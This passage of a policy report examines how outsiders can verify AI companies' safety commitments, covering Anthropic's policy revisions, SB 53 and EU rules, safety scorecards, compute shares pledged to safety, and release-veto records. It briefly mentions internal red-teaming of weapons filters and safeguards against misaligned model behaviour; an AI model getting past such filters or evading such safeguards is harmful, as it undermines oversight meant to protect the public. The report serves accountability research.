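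A checkable version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> If the Responsible Scaling Officer finds that a model is highly capable, and no competitor has released a model within five points of it on a named public index, Anthropic will publish that finding within 14 days. It will not release the model or start training a larger one until an outside reviewer approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust publishes a report accepting the safety argument. If the board ends the delay because Anthropic no longer has that lead, it will name the competing model and give its reasons within seven days. If Anthropic misses a deadline, the trust will publish a notice of breach.

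An outsider could check this version by looking up the index, counting the days and reading the reviewer's report. Outsiders still couldn't see the first step, the officer's finding that the model is highly capable, and the officer could avoid the whole procedure by never making that finding. A fixed index might also stop tracking what matters, leaving Anthropic bound by a bad measure. Anthropic dropped its own lists of required controls for future models partly because it found them "overly rigid". Rigidity is a fair objection to the rewritten clause too, though a company could answer it by changing the index publicly and giving its reasons.

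Anthropic gives some of its goals a deadline and a measure of success. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. But Anthropic graded the result itself, and it describes these roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

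### What comparing versions reveals

A company that weakens a promise may not say so plainly, so outsiders compare the old text with the new. Anthropic makes this easier than most companies do. It lists eight versions of its policy since September 2023 and offers a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for four of them, though not for version 3.0, the largest change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting sensibly or backing away from its commitments.

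Even small revisions to a safety policy are informative. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, to its newest models. That month it also amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Either change may have been reasonable, but both relaxed a requirement around the time the company had trouble meeting it or first had to meet it.

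Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the policy's central promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone. It still promises a delay in the clear-lead case described above, and also if every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has yet to match them.

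Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, particularly in biology, where models passed the quick tests but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly. The strongest security level in a RAND Corporation report, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" even with a company's best efforts. Anthropic also argued in the policy itself that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

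Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure. But if crossing a threshold would stop the business, everyone who runs the test has a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Such a strict rule can therefore make the test results less reliable, and outsiders usually see only the company's conclusion.

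Critics replied that Anthropic had kept the promise only while it was convenient. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. Gallagher points out that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. When the activist Nathan Calvin criticised the change again in October 2026, Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as withholding its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June.

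Karnofsky made another defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had included a warning that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He is right about the text, but this also means the old pledge was weaker evidence than many readers thought. Its force came from the embarrassment of breaking it, which Anthropic accepted when it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the levels at which the pledge would have been hardest to keep, so nobody learned whether it would have kept it then.

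Version 3.0 also made some things easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the danger from its models, every three to six months. It published one in February 2026 and another in August, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on changes to the policy. In some cases an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version of the report and comment publicly, including on whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for such a review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promises to commission a review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, but the clause does not require it to publish the result.

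These duties require companies to produce documents, and a company could meet all of them while releasing a model its reviewers thought dangerous. A company that drops a duty to pause may still pause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and presented it as the company's own decision to meet a higher standard, so it doesn't test whether Anthropic obeys a rule it would prefer to ignore.

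### What the law makes public

Until 2026, an American developer could withdraw its framework without breaking any AI-specific law. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to send a framework to the EU's AI Office.

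| Law | Open to the public | Sent to regulators | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Framework, changes to it, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months of catastrophic risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Framework | Serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
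| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full framework, reports on each model, serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Outsiders would often learn more from the material sent to regulators than from the published framework. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before release, and under SB 53 it sends risk summaries for that period to California's Office of Emergency Services, as the National Law Review explains. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that the information will be anonymised and combined. A reader might learn that companies reported nine serious incidents in a year, but not whether one company had all nine.

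The confidential reports still give outsiders some indirect help. SB 53 penalises materially false statements about compliance, and a state official who holds the incident reports can compare them with the company's public statements. Lying in a framework is therefore riskier for a company than it was in 2024. The law also protects staff who report dangers.

Under SB 53, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, because the state can fine it for breaking its own framework but the law sets few minimum standards for what the framework must contain. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. An outsider who finds a detailed promise in the policy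 should therefore check whether it also appears in the legally binding framework.

Others think it was right to leave the content open. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, has argued that the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to set good standards. This is a reasonable argument against detailed rules on safeguards, but it applies less well to governance, because a duty to name the person who approves a release would not go out of date as models improved.

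The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found no ambiguity in the text. A spokesperson told Fortune's Nolan (2026) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance".

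No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public since then. Only the state's attorney general can bring one, so the Midas Project could not take its reading of the clause to court. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that OpenAI complied, because the attorney general may have agreed with OpenAI, may still be investigating or may never have looked into the matter. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

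### Scoring companies against their promises

Several groups have systematically read all these documents and scored the companies on them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024, ignoring press reports and leaks. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple was last with 13%.

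OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one indicator, too small a gap to mean much. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, before the whole team settled the rest. That is weaker agreement than it sounds, because with yes-or-no marks and an average near 50%, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.

The totals also include some points that are easy to earn. A company that makes no images or audio automatically passes the four indicators on labelling AI-generated images and audio, which are worth 13 percentage points. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, passed on protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

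Few of the 30 indicators concern structural commitments, and companies did badly on those. One is whether the company's trust and safety team has enough resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed, so its 83% score is poor evidence that anyone inside the company could have blocked a launch. Anthropic was the only company to indicate that it had a programme to detect threats from insiders.

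Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, scoring each of the twelve from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for every score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the scores are low partly because the standard is demanding and partly because companies haven't adopted practices that others already use.

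G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on external audit, with 90% for promising annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework. SaferAI, which conducted the study, had helped G42 write that framework and disclosed this conflict of interest. Anthropic scored 75% because its promised review covers only procedure. OpenAI scored 50% for promising outside checks on its security and safeguards, but not an audit of the whole framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%. All these scores are for written promises, so a company could score 90% without having been audited.

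Scores can also lag behind a company's actual structure. Anthropic received 25% for board oversight because its framework described no board committee for risk. OpenAI received 90% because its framework describes the Safety and Security Committee and the board's power to reverse a decision. By late 2026 Anthropic had a board risk committee, which outsiders could learn from its prospectus.

The latest large scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the underlying scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for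 OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind.

The index uses information that companies supply as well as what they publish, so it can include some facts that the other two studies miss. Fortune (2025) reported that a panel of academics and governance experts graded the companies for the previous edition, and that five of the eight companies answered the institute's survey. Those answers are still the companies' own accounts. The reviewers in 2026 also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first in the same year it gave up its best-known promise, because the grades cover many other things and the ranking only compares companies with one another.

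### What a zero means

In their study, Wang and colleagues give a company zero on an indicator if they find no adequate public evidence that it kept its commitment. They acknowledge that a company that kept a commitment without telling anyone therefore gets the same score as one that broke it. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did.

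The problem is worst for security. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The average score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its main text. Only the lower figure fits the other results. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two that scored above zero must have met one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48. These scores reflect only what companies disclosed, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it.

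What an outsider can learn from a company's silence depends on what an honest company would gain by speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of companies with good weight security keep quiet about it, as do all the companies without it. Starting from even odds, silence lowers an outsider's belief that the security is good from 50% to about 41%. A bug bounty works only if people know about it, so a company that runs one has a strong reason to publicise it. If 5% of such companies fail to do so, silence lowers belief that a bounty exists from 50% to about 5%. The study gives a zero for silence in both cases, but silence about a bounty is much stronger evidence that the company doesn't have one. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero for bounties and other outside reporting.

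If a company promises to publish something and doesn't, outsiders can see the breach without an inside source, because a promise to publish can't be kept in secret. xAI's framework committed it to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report such results.

A fairer scorecard would use separate marks for evidence that the company kept the promise, evidence that it broke it, and no evidence either way. Scorers could also ask the companies. Wang and colleagues report that a journalist at MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original White House signatories in 2024 and that six answered. A specific answer gives later investigators something to test. A refusal to answer is also more informative than finding nothing on a company's website, because the company knows it was asked.

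### Why scorecards disagree

Investors have had the same trouble for years with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance conduct. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six rating agencies and found that the correlation between any two ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They traced 56% of the divergence to measurement, meaning that agencies used different indicators for the same quality, such as staff turnover or lawsuits for the treatment of workers. Another 38% came from which qualities an agency included, and only 6% from the weights it gave them.

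Meta's score varies widely between scorecards. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Most of the gap in Meta's scores seems to come from scope. Stelling and colleagues counted only written commitments, and Meta's framework had more explicit ones on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count safety research and model cards. The 21% is therefore the better guide to whether Meta made specific promises, while the 5% is closer to an opinion of its safety work as a whole.

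The two academic studies agree much better about which companies are ahead.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

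Across these eight companies, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.85, higher than that between any two agencies in *Aggregate Confusion*. The studies don't independently confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their promises best, because both mark documents the companies wrote about themselves. A company with a large policy team that writes clearly would do well in both. The scores also differ widely in level. Microsoft's 73% and 18% are both defensible, because one study required some evidence of a basic step and the other compared a framework with nuclear and aviation practice.

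Berg and colleagues also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to give it higher scores in every category. An expert panel grading famous AI developers could easily do the same. Researchers could test for this by having a second group score the framework texts with the company names removed, although some frameworks would still be easy to recognise.

Scores on individual criteria are more useful than total scores for checking a structural commitment. For example, all twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside assessors report their findings without interference. The study covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.0 lets the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. Anthropic would now probably earn some credit on that criterion.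 It would probably lose marks on the criterion for halting development, where version 2.2 scored 50%, because it has since given up its promise to stop. Its total might hardly change, because the gain and the loss could offset each other.

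## How much computing power goes to safety work

To check whether an AI developer gave safety work a promised share of its computing power, or compute, an outsider needs to know how much compute went to safety and how much the company had in total. Outsiders can roughly estimate the total, but they have almost no way to see how much went to safety. This makes the promise hard to check, although it looks easier to check than most safety promises because it is a number.

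### Why outsiders see totals but not purposes

OpenAI's total computing power is the best documented, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, converts these figures into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing power from press reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, using plausible rental prices, and got a broadly similar answer.

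Estimates for other companies are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had at least 1 million H100s at the end of 2025, based partly on an OpenAI memo about Anthropic and partly on the size of an Amazon campus in Indiana. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Google DeepMind shares it with cloud customers and other Google products. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly less than half. Meta divides its chips between its most advanced models and the systems that choose posts for Instagram feeds. Outsiders therefore don't know the total compute available for AI development at Google or Meta, which they would need to calculate the share that goes to safety.

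None of these methods reveals what a chip was used for. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the contracts can show how much capacity a developer bought and for how long. But under the same contract, a developer can use a chip to answer customers' questions on Monday, train its next model on Tuesday and test an old model for deception on Wednesday. Training a model to be more honest uses the same chips, and much the same electricity, as training it to write better code.

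The developer can tell safety work from other work because its own systems can record who started each job and which code and data it used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies build a public disclosure from these records. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs by purpose and add up the chip-hours for each category. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (reported in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is already roughly true of total compute, and it could become true of the safety share if someone outside the company could inspect the job records.

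### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a research team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the opening lines, the company said it was dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it said the compute would be used "over the next four years" to solve superintelligence alignment, and that it expected many teams to contribute.

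The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The sources said the team got its chips through the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

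One of the sources told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Kahn's report is fairly strong evidence about what the team received. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and five of the sources agreed. They said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, while another source said it had existed from the start. This disagreement about timing suggests the sources were probably not repeating an agreed story. But members of a team know their own allocation much better than they know what other teams spend on safety.

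OpenAI later defended its record in a letter to senators in the summer of 2024, writing that it continued to uphold the commitment, which it said covered safety work across the company. The announcement can be read this way because it mentions many teams. But it introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, and people who followed OpenAI had generally understood the compute to be for that team. A company-wide commitment is also much harder to check, because the result depends on what every team counts as safety work.

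The words "secured to date" matter even more, because they limit the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post, however, reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to mean a fifth of everything the company would acquire by 2027.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, reserves 20,000 of them for safety and then triples its capacity every year. The reserved chips make up 6.7% of capacity after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. The company still reserves all 20,000 chips, as it promised, but anyone who remembers only "20% for safety" would think it had abandoned nearly all of its commitment.

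OpenAI's real growth was close to this invented case. A fifth of its electrical capacity at the end of 2023, the nearest date with a capacity figure, was 6.7% of its capacity a year later and 2.1% the year after. Measured in H100s, the share fell faster, to 5% and then 1.2%, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

This growth does not explain what Kahn's sources described, because they compared the team's allocation with the July 2023 stock. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, also puts the team's share low, at 1% to 2% of compute. If capacity was tripling yearly, a fifth of the July 2023 stock would still have been about 8% of the total when the team ended in May 2024. Even if the New Yorker measured against that larger total, the team received far less than an even four-year reservation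 would have given it.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still deliver under the most generous reading. Reserving 20,000 H100s for four years comes to 80,000 H100-years of computing. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to roughly quadruple in 2026, to about 6.8 million H100s. OpenAI could then supply all 80,000 H100-years in a single year with about 1.2% of its chips, but outsiders could not tell whether it had. If OpenAI had promised a share of each quarter's research compute and published the chip-hours, outsiders could have spotted a shortfall within months.

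### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026, covers how the company allocates compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well the company oversees its AI agents. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was about 12%.

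Press accounts disagree about what the 12% measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treats it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, whether or not the research was about safety. Ghaffary reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

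The Reuters reading is very probably correct. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* give the same reading. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) is the most explicit, reporting that 12% of the research compute that AI agents directed went to safety projects. Bloomberg's range also makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. But Bloomberg's phrase "safety monitoring" is misleading, because Infobae's examples of what Anthropic counted are alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and evaluations.

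On this reading, AI-driven work can have used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, because at half, its safety work alone would make up the entire 6%. If it used a quarter, 4% of the remaining compute would have gone to safety. The gap between 6% and 12% may mean that Anthropic steers its agents towards safety, or only that humans still direct the largest training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute and count as capability work.

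Research that makes models both safer and more capable is common, and Anthropic had to decide how to count it. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research and also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason.

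This rule is stricter than splitting such work evenly, but someone at Anthropic still has to judge whether a project leans towards safety. Dean and Larsen propose an even stricter rule, under which any work that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's 6% would probably be lower under their rule.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, and they expect companies to relabel work to get around a limit. Somebody checking a safety pledge has the same reason to be strict, because a company looks better the more of its work it counts as safety. However, a strict rule gives no credit for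 research that makes a product both safer and better, and some of that research may be very useful.

A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety researchers use 3,000 chips every week. In a week when the whole research division uses 30,000, the safety share is 10%. If a large training run raises the division's use to 60,000, the share drops to 5%, even though safety researchers still use 3,000. A burst of safety testing before a release would raise the share. Anthropic chose the week and published the result two months later, so outsiders can't tell whether the week was typical.

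There is still some reason to trust the number. A company trying to impress people could easily have produced a figure larger than 6%, and Anthropic published this small one with its counting rule. It also plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these measurements and to report them regularly, which would make it harder to pick a flattering week. For now, the figures are Anthropic's own. The 6% is also a measurement, not a pledge, so Anthropic would break no promise if the next figure were 3%.

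A low share of compute does not necessarily mean that a developer neglects safety. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls compute an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise. A team that spends a month reading a model's reasoning for signs of deception may use very few chips, so its compute share is a poor measure of its work. But the share can determine which research gets done by a team like Superalignment, which lacked the chips for its larger experiments.

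### Changing the percentage without moving a chip

A company that reports the share of its computing power going to safety can choose both what counts as safety and what total to divide by. A hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips. It uses 50,000 to serve customers, 5,000 to run filters that catch misuse and 40,000 for research, and 5,000 are idle. Of the research chips, 2,000 do pure safety work, 6,000 do work that serves safety and capability equally, and 32,000 do capability work, including 20,000 on one large training run.

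| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research compute | Share of research compute without the large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety work only | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Pure safety work and half of the mixed work | 5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Pure safety work and all of the mixed work | 8% | 20% | 40% |

The developer could truthfully report any of these nine figures. It could also count its misuse filters as safety work, which would raise the bottom-left figure from 8% to 13%. Many people would accept that, but the developer may need the filters anyway to keep selling its product, and they don't advance safety research.

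Total compute is the better denominator for judging how a company balances safety against everything else it does. But safety's share of total compute falls whenever the product attracts more customers, even if the research division changes nothing. Research compute avoids that problem and suits a promise about research priorities. Leaving out the largest training run is harder to justify, because that run produces the model the safety work is meant to make safe.

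Comparing OpenAI's 20% with Anthropic's 6% is also misleading because they are percentages of different things. A fifth of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2023 was about 20,000 H100s. If Anthropic had 1 million H100s and used half of them for research, 6% of that half would be 30,000. The total is rough and the one-half is invented, so this calculation can't establish which company committed more, but Anthropic's 6% could easily be the larger amount of computing power.

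Companies could avoid much of this confusion by publishing a full breakdown of their compute. Dean and Larsen give an example in which 64% goes to capability research, 4% to other research, 4% to misuse filters and 19% to serving customers, with the rest idle or producing data that feeds back into training. Readers can then calculate that the other research uses 4% of all compute and about 6% of research compute. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies update the breakdown every two weeks and publish with it their method, their estimated error and the rates they used to convert different chips into one unit.

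They would also have the company describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, drawn at random so that a project using twice the compute is twice as likely to appear. If 20% of the compute in that category actually went to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project more than 99% of the time. If only 5% did, the chance would be about 79%. But readers would have to recognise the mislabelled project from a description the company wrote.

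For that reason, Dean and Larsen want an outside auditor to verify the disclosure. They also want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties, first in the frameworks California requires under SB 53 and later in financial disclosures. Anthropic's prospectus, one such disclosure, appears to give no figure for safety spending. Dean and Larsen argue that with further safeguards, including records that are harder to forge, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research. But if it means six percentage points of all compute, the error would be too large to check a safety share that is itself only 6%.

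### Headcount, job adverts, papers and grants

Without a breakdown of computing power, outsiders rely on proxies, which can mislead badly. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips and that this held back its more ambitious ideas. Yet the signs visible to outsiders in late 2023 were good. A co-founder was in charge, the company had said it was recruiting top researchers, and in December the team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

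Some safety research needs expertise more than chips, and headcount is a way to track that expertise. Outsiders can estimate headcount from staff pages, professional networking profiles and the author lists of papers. Departures are often easier to confirm than total numbers, because people announce them. A Fortune (2024) article on safety researchers leaving OpenAI named eight people, besides Sutskever and Leike, who had left the company, including the co-founder John Schulman. But a list of departures doesn't show how many people joined in the same period, or whether those who stayed could get their work done.

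A company can inflate its safety headcount by changing job titles, or by counting content moderators and security engineers alongside alignment researchers. Reorganisations also make headcounts unreliable, even when the company doesn't intend to mislead. After OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, an outsider could have counted the team's 25 or so remaining staff as 25 safety researchers in other teams, or as none. Asking how researchers spend their time would give a better answer than counting titles. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes researchers' time among its proposed measures of how far AI automates its own development. A company that reported this measure would still have to decide which hours were safety work.

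Job adverts show what a company intends to do, usually months before headcount changes. They are public and dated, and outsiders can archive them before the company takes them down. They are also among the easiest signs to fake, since a company can leave an advert up for a year without hiring anyone, or advertise the same position in four cities. The number of adverts is therefore less informative than their text. If a company uses an advert to name the manager a safety researcher will report to, or to promise a specific compute budget, new staff can compare this with what they find when they arrive.

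Compute grants to outside researchers are easier to confirm because the recipients can say what they received. But grants don't measure how a company divides its own chips. A company may also value a grant at the retail price of its services, which is more than they cost to provide, and count credits that expire unused. Grants are also tiny compared with a large developer's own use. A $10 million grant would be about 0.06% of the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025.

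Published papers are better evidence than adverts that somebody did the work, though a company can still inflate the count by splitting one project into several papers or by calling ordinary product research safety. The safety share of a company's papers can also rise because the company has become more secretive. Suppose a developer publishes 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers one year. If it does the same research the next year but withholds 60 capability papers to protect them from competitors, the safety share of its publications rises from 20% to 50%.

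Papers are most useful for checking a compute pledge when they report how many chip-hours their experiments used. Adding these up gives a minimum for the company's safety compute. If a developer's safety papers reported 2,000 H100-years in one year, outsiders who trusted the papers would know it had used at least that much. That would be about 0.1% of the total for a company with 1.7 million H100s running all year. The real share could be many times higher, because companies don't publish all their safety work and many papers leave out the chip-hours.

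## Whether anyone uses the power to stop a release

When someone stops a model's release, there is usually no public record of it. Outsiders can therefore know that a committee has the legal power to block releases, as they do in OpenAI's case, without knowing whether it has ever blocked one.

### From test results to launch

Under the release process OpenAI described in December 2023, a Safety Advisory Group of staff from different parts of the company would review the reports on each model's safety tests and send them to the company's leaders and board at the same time. The leaders would decide, and the board could reverse their decision, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI later gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay releases as well.

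Sending the reports to both groups at once is a sensible precaution because it stops executives who want to launch from keeping a bad result from directors who might object. It works only if the reports are complete and the directors have time to read them.

The table below follows a model through these steps. The last column is a judgement about what usually happens at a large developer.

| Step | What happens | What the public usually learns |
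|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour | Selected results, in the model card at launch |
| Advisory group | Staff from several teams review the results and make a recommendation | That the group exists, but not what it recommended |
| Executives | They launch, delay, restrict or cancel the model | Their decision to launch, and sometimes a delay |
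| Board committee | Directors review the decision and can delay the launch | The committee's members and powers, but rarely what it decided |
| Launch | Customers get access | The date, the price, who has access and the model card |

If a model fails at any step before launch, there is usually no public record that it existed, unless the company had already announced it or somebody told a journalist about it.

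Outsiders can also learn how much power the testers have from the order of the steps. In 2024 the Sun Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet it. The company had invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began, according to the report, which relied on three anonymous sources. OpenAI could have cancelled the party, so the invitation doesn't prove that the launch would have gone ahead whatever the tests found. But once a company has set a date, anyone who asks for more time has to justify missing it. To check the order, outsiders would need to know when a company set its launch date and when it finished testing.

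### What a record without vetoes can mean

Twelve reviews without a block are too few to show that a safety committee never blocks a release. If a committee blocks a fraction *p* of the models it reviews, the chance that it approves 12 in a row is (1 − *p*)¹², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.22. At 95% confidence, 12 straight approvals are therefore compatible with a blocking rate of up to about 22%.

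The calculation assumes that every model has the same chance of being blocked and that the reviews are independent. Even then, the committee would need 59 reviews without a veto to bring the upper limit down to 5%. At four major models a year, that would take nearly 15 years, and by then the company would probably have replaced most of the committee.

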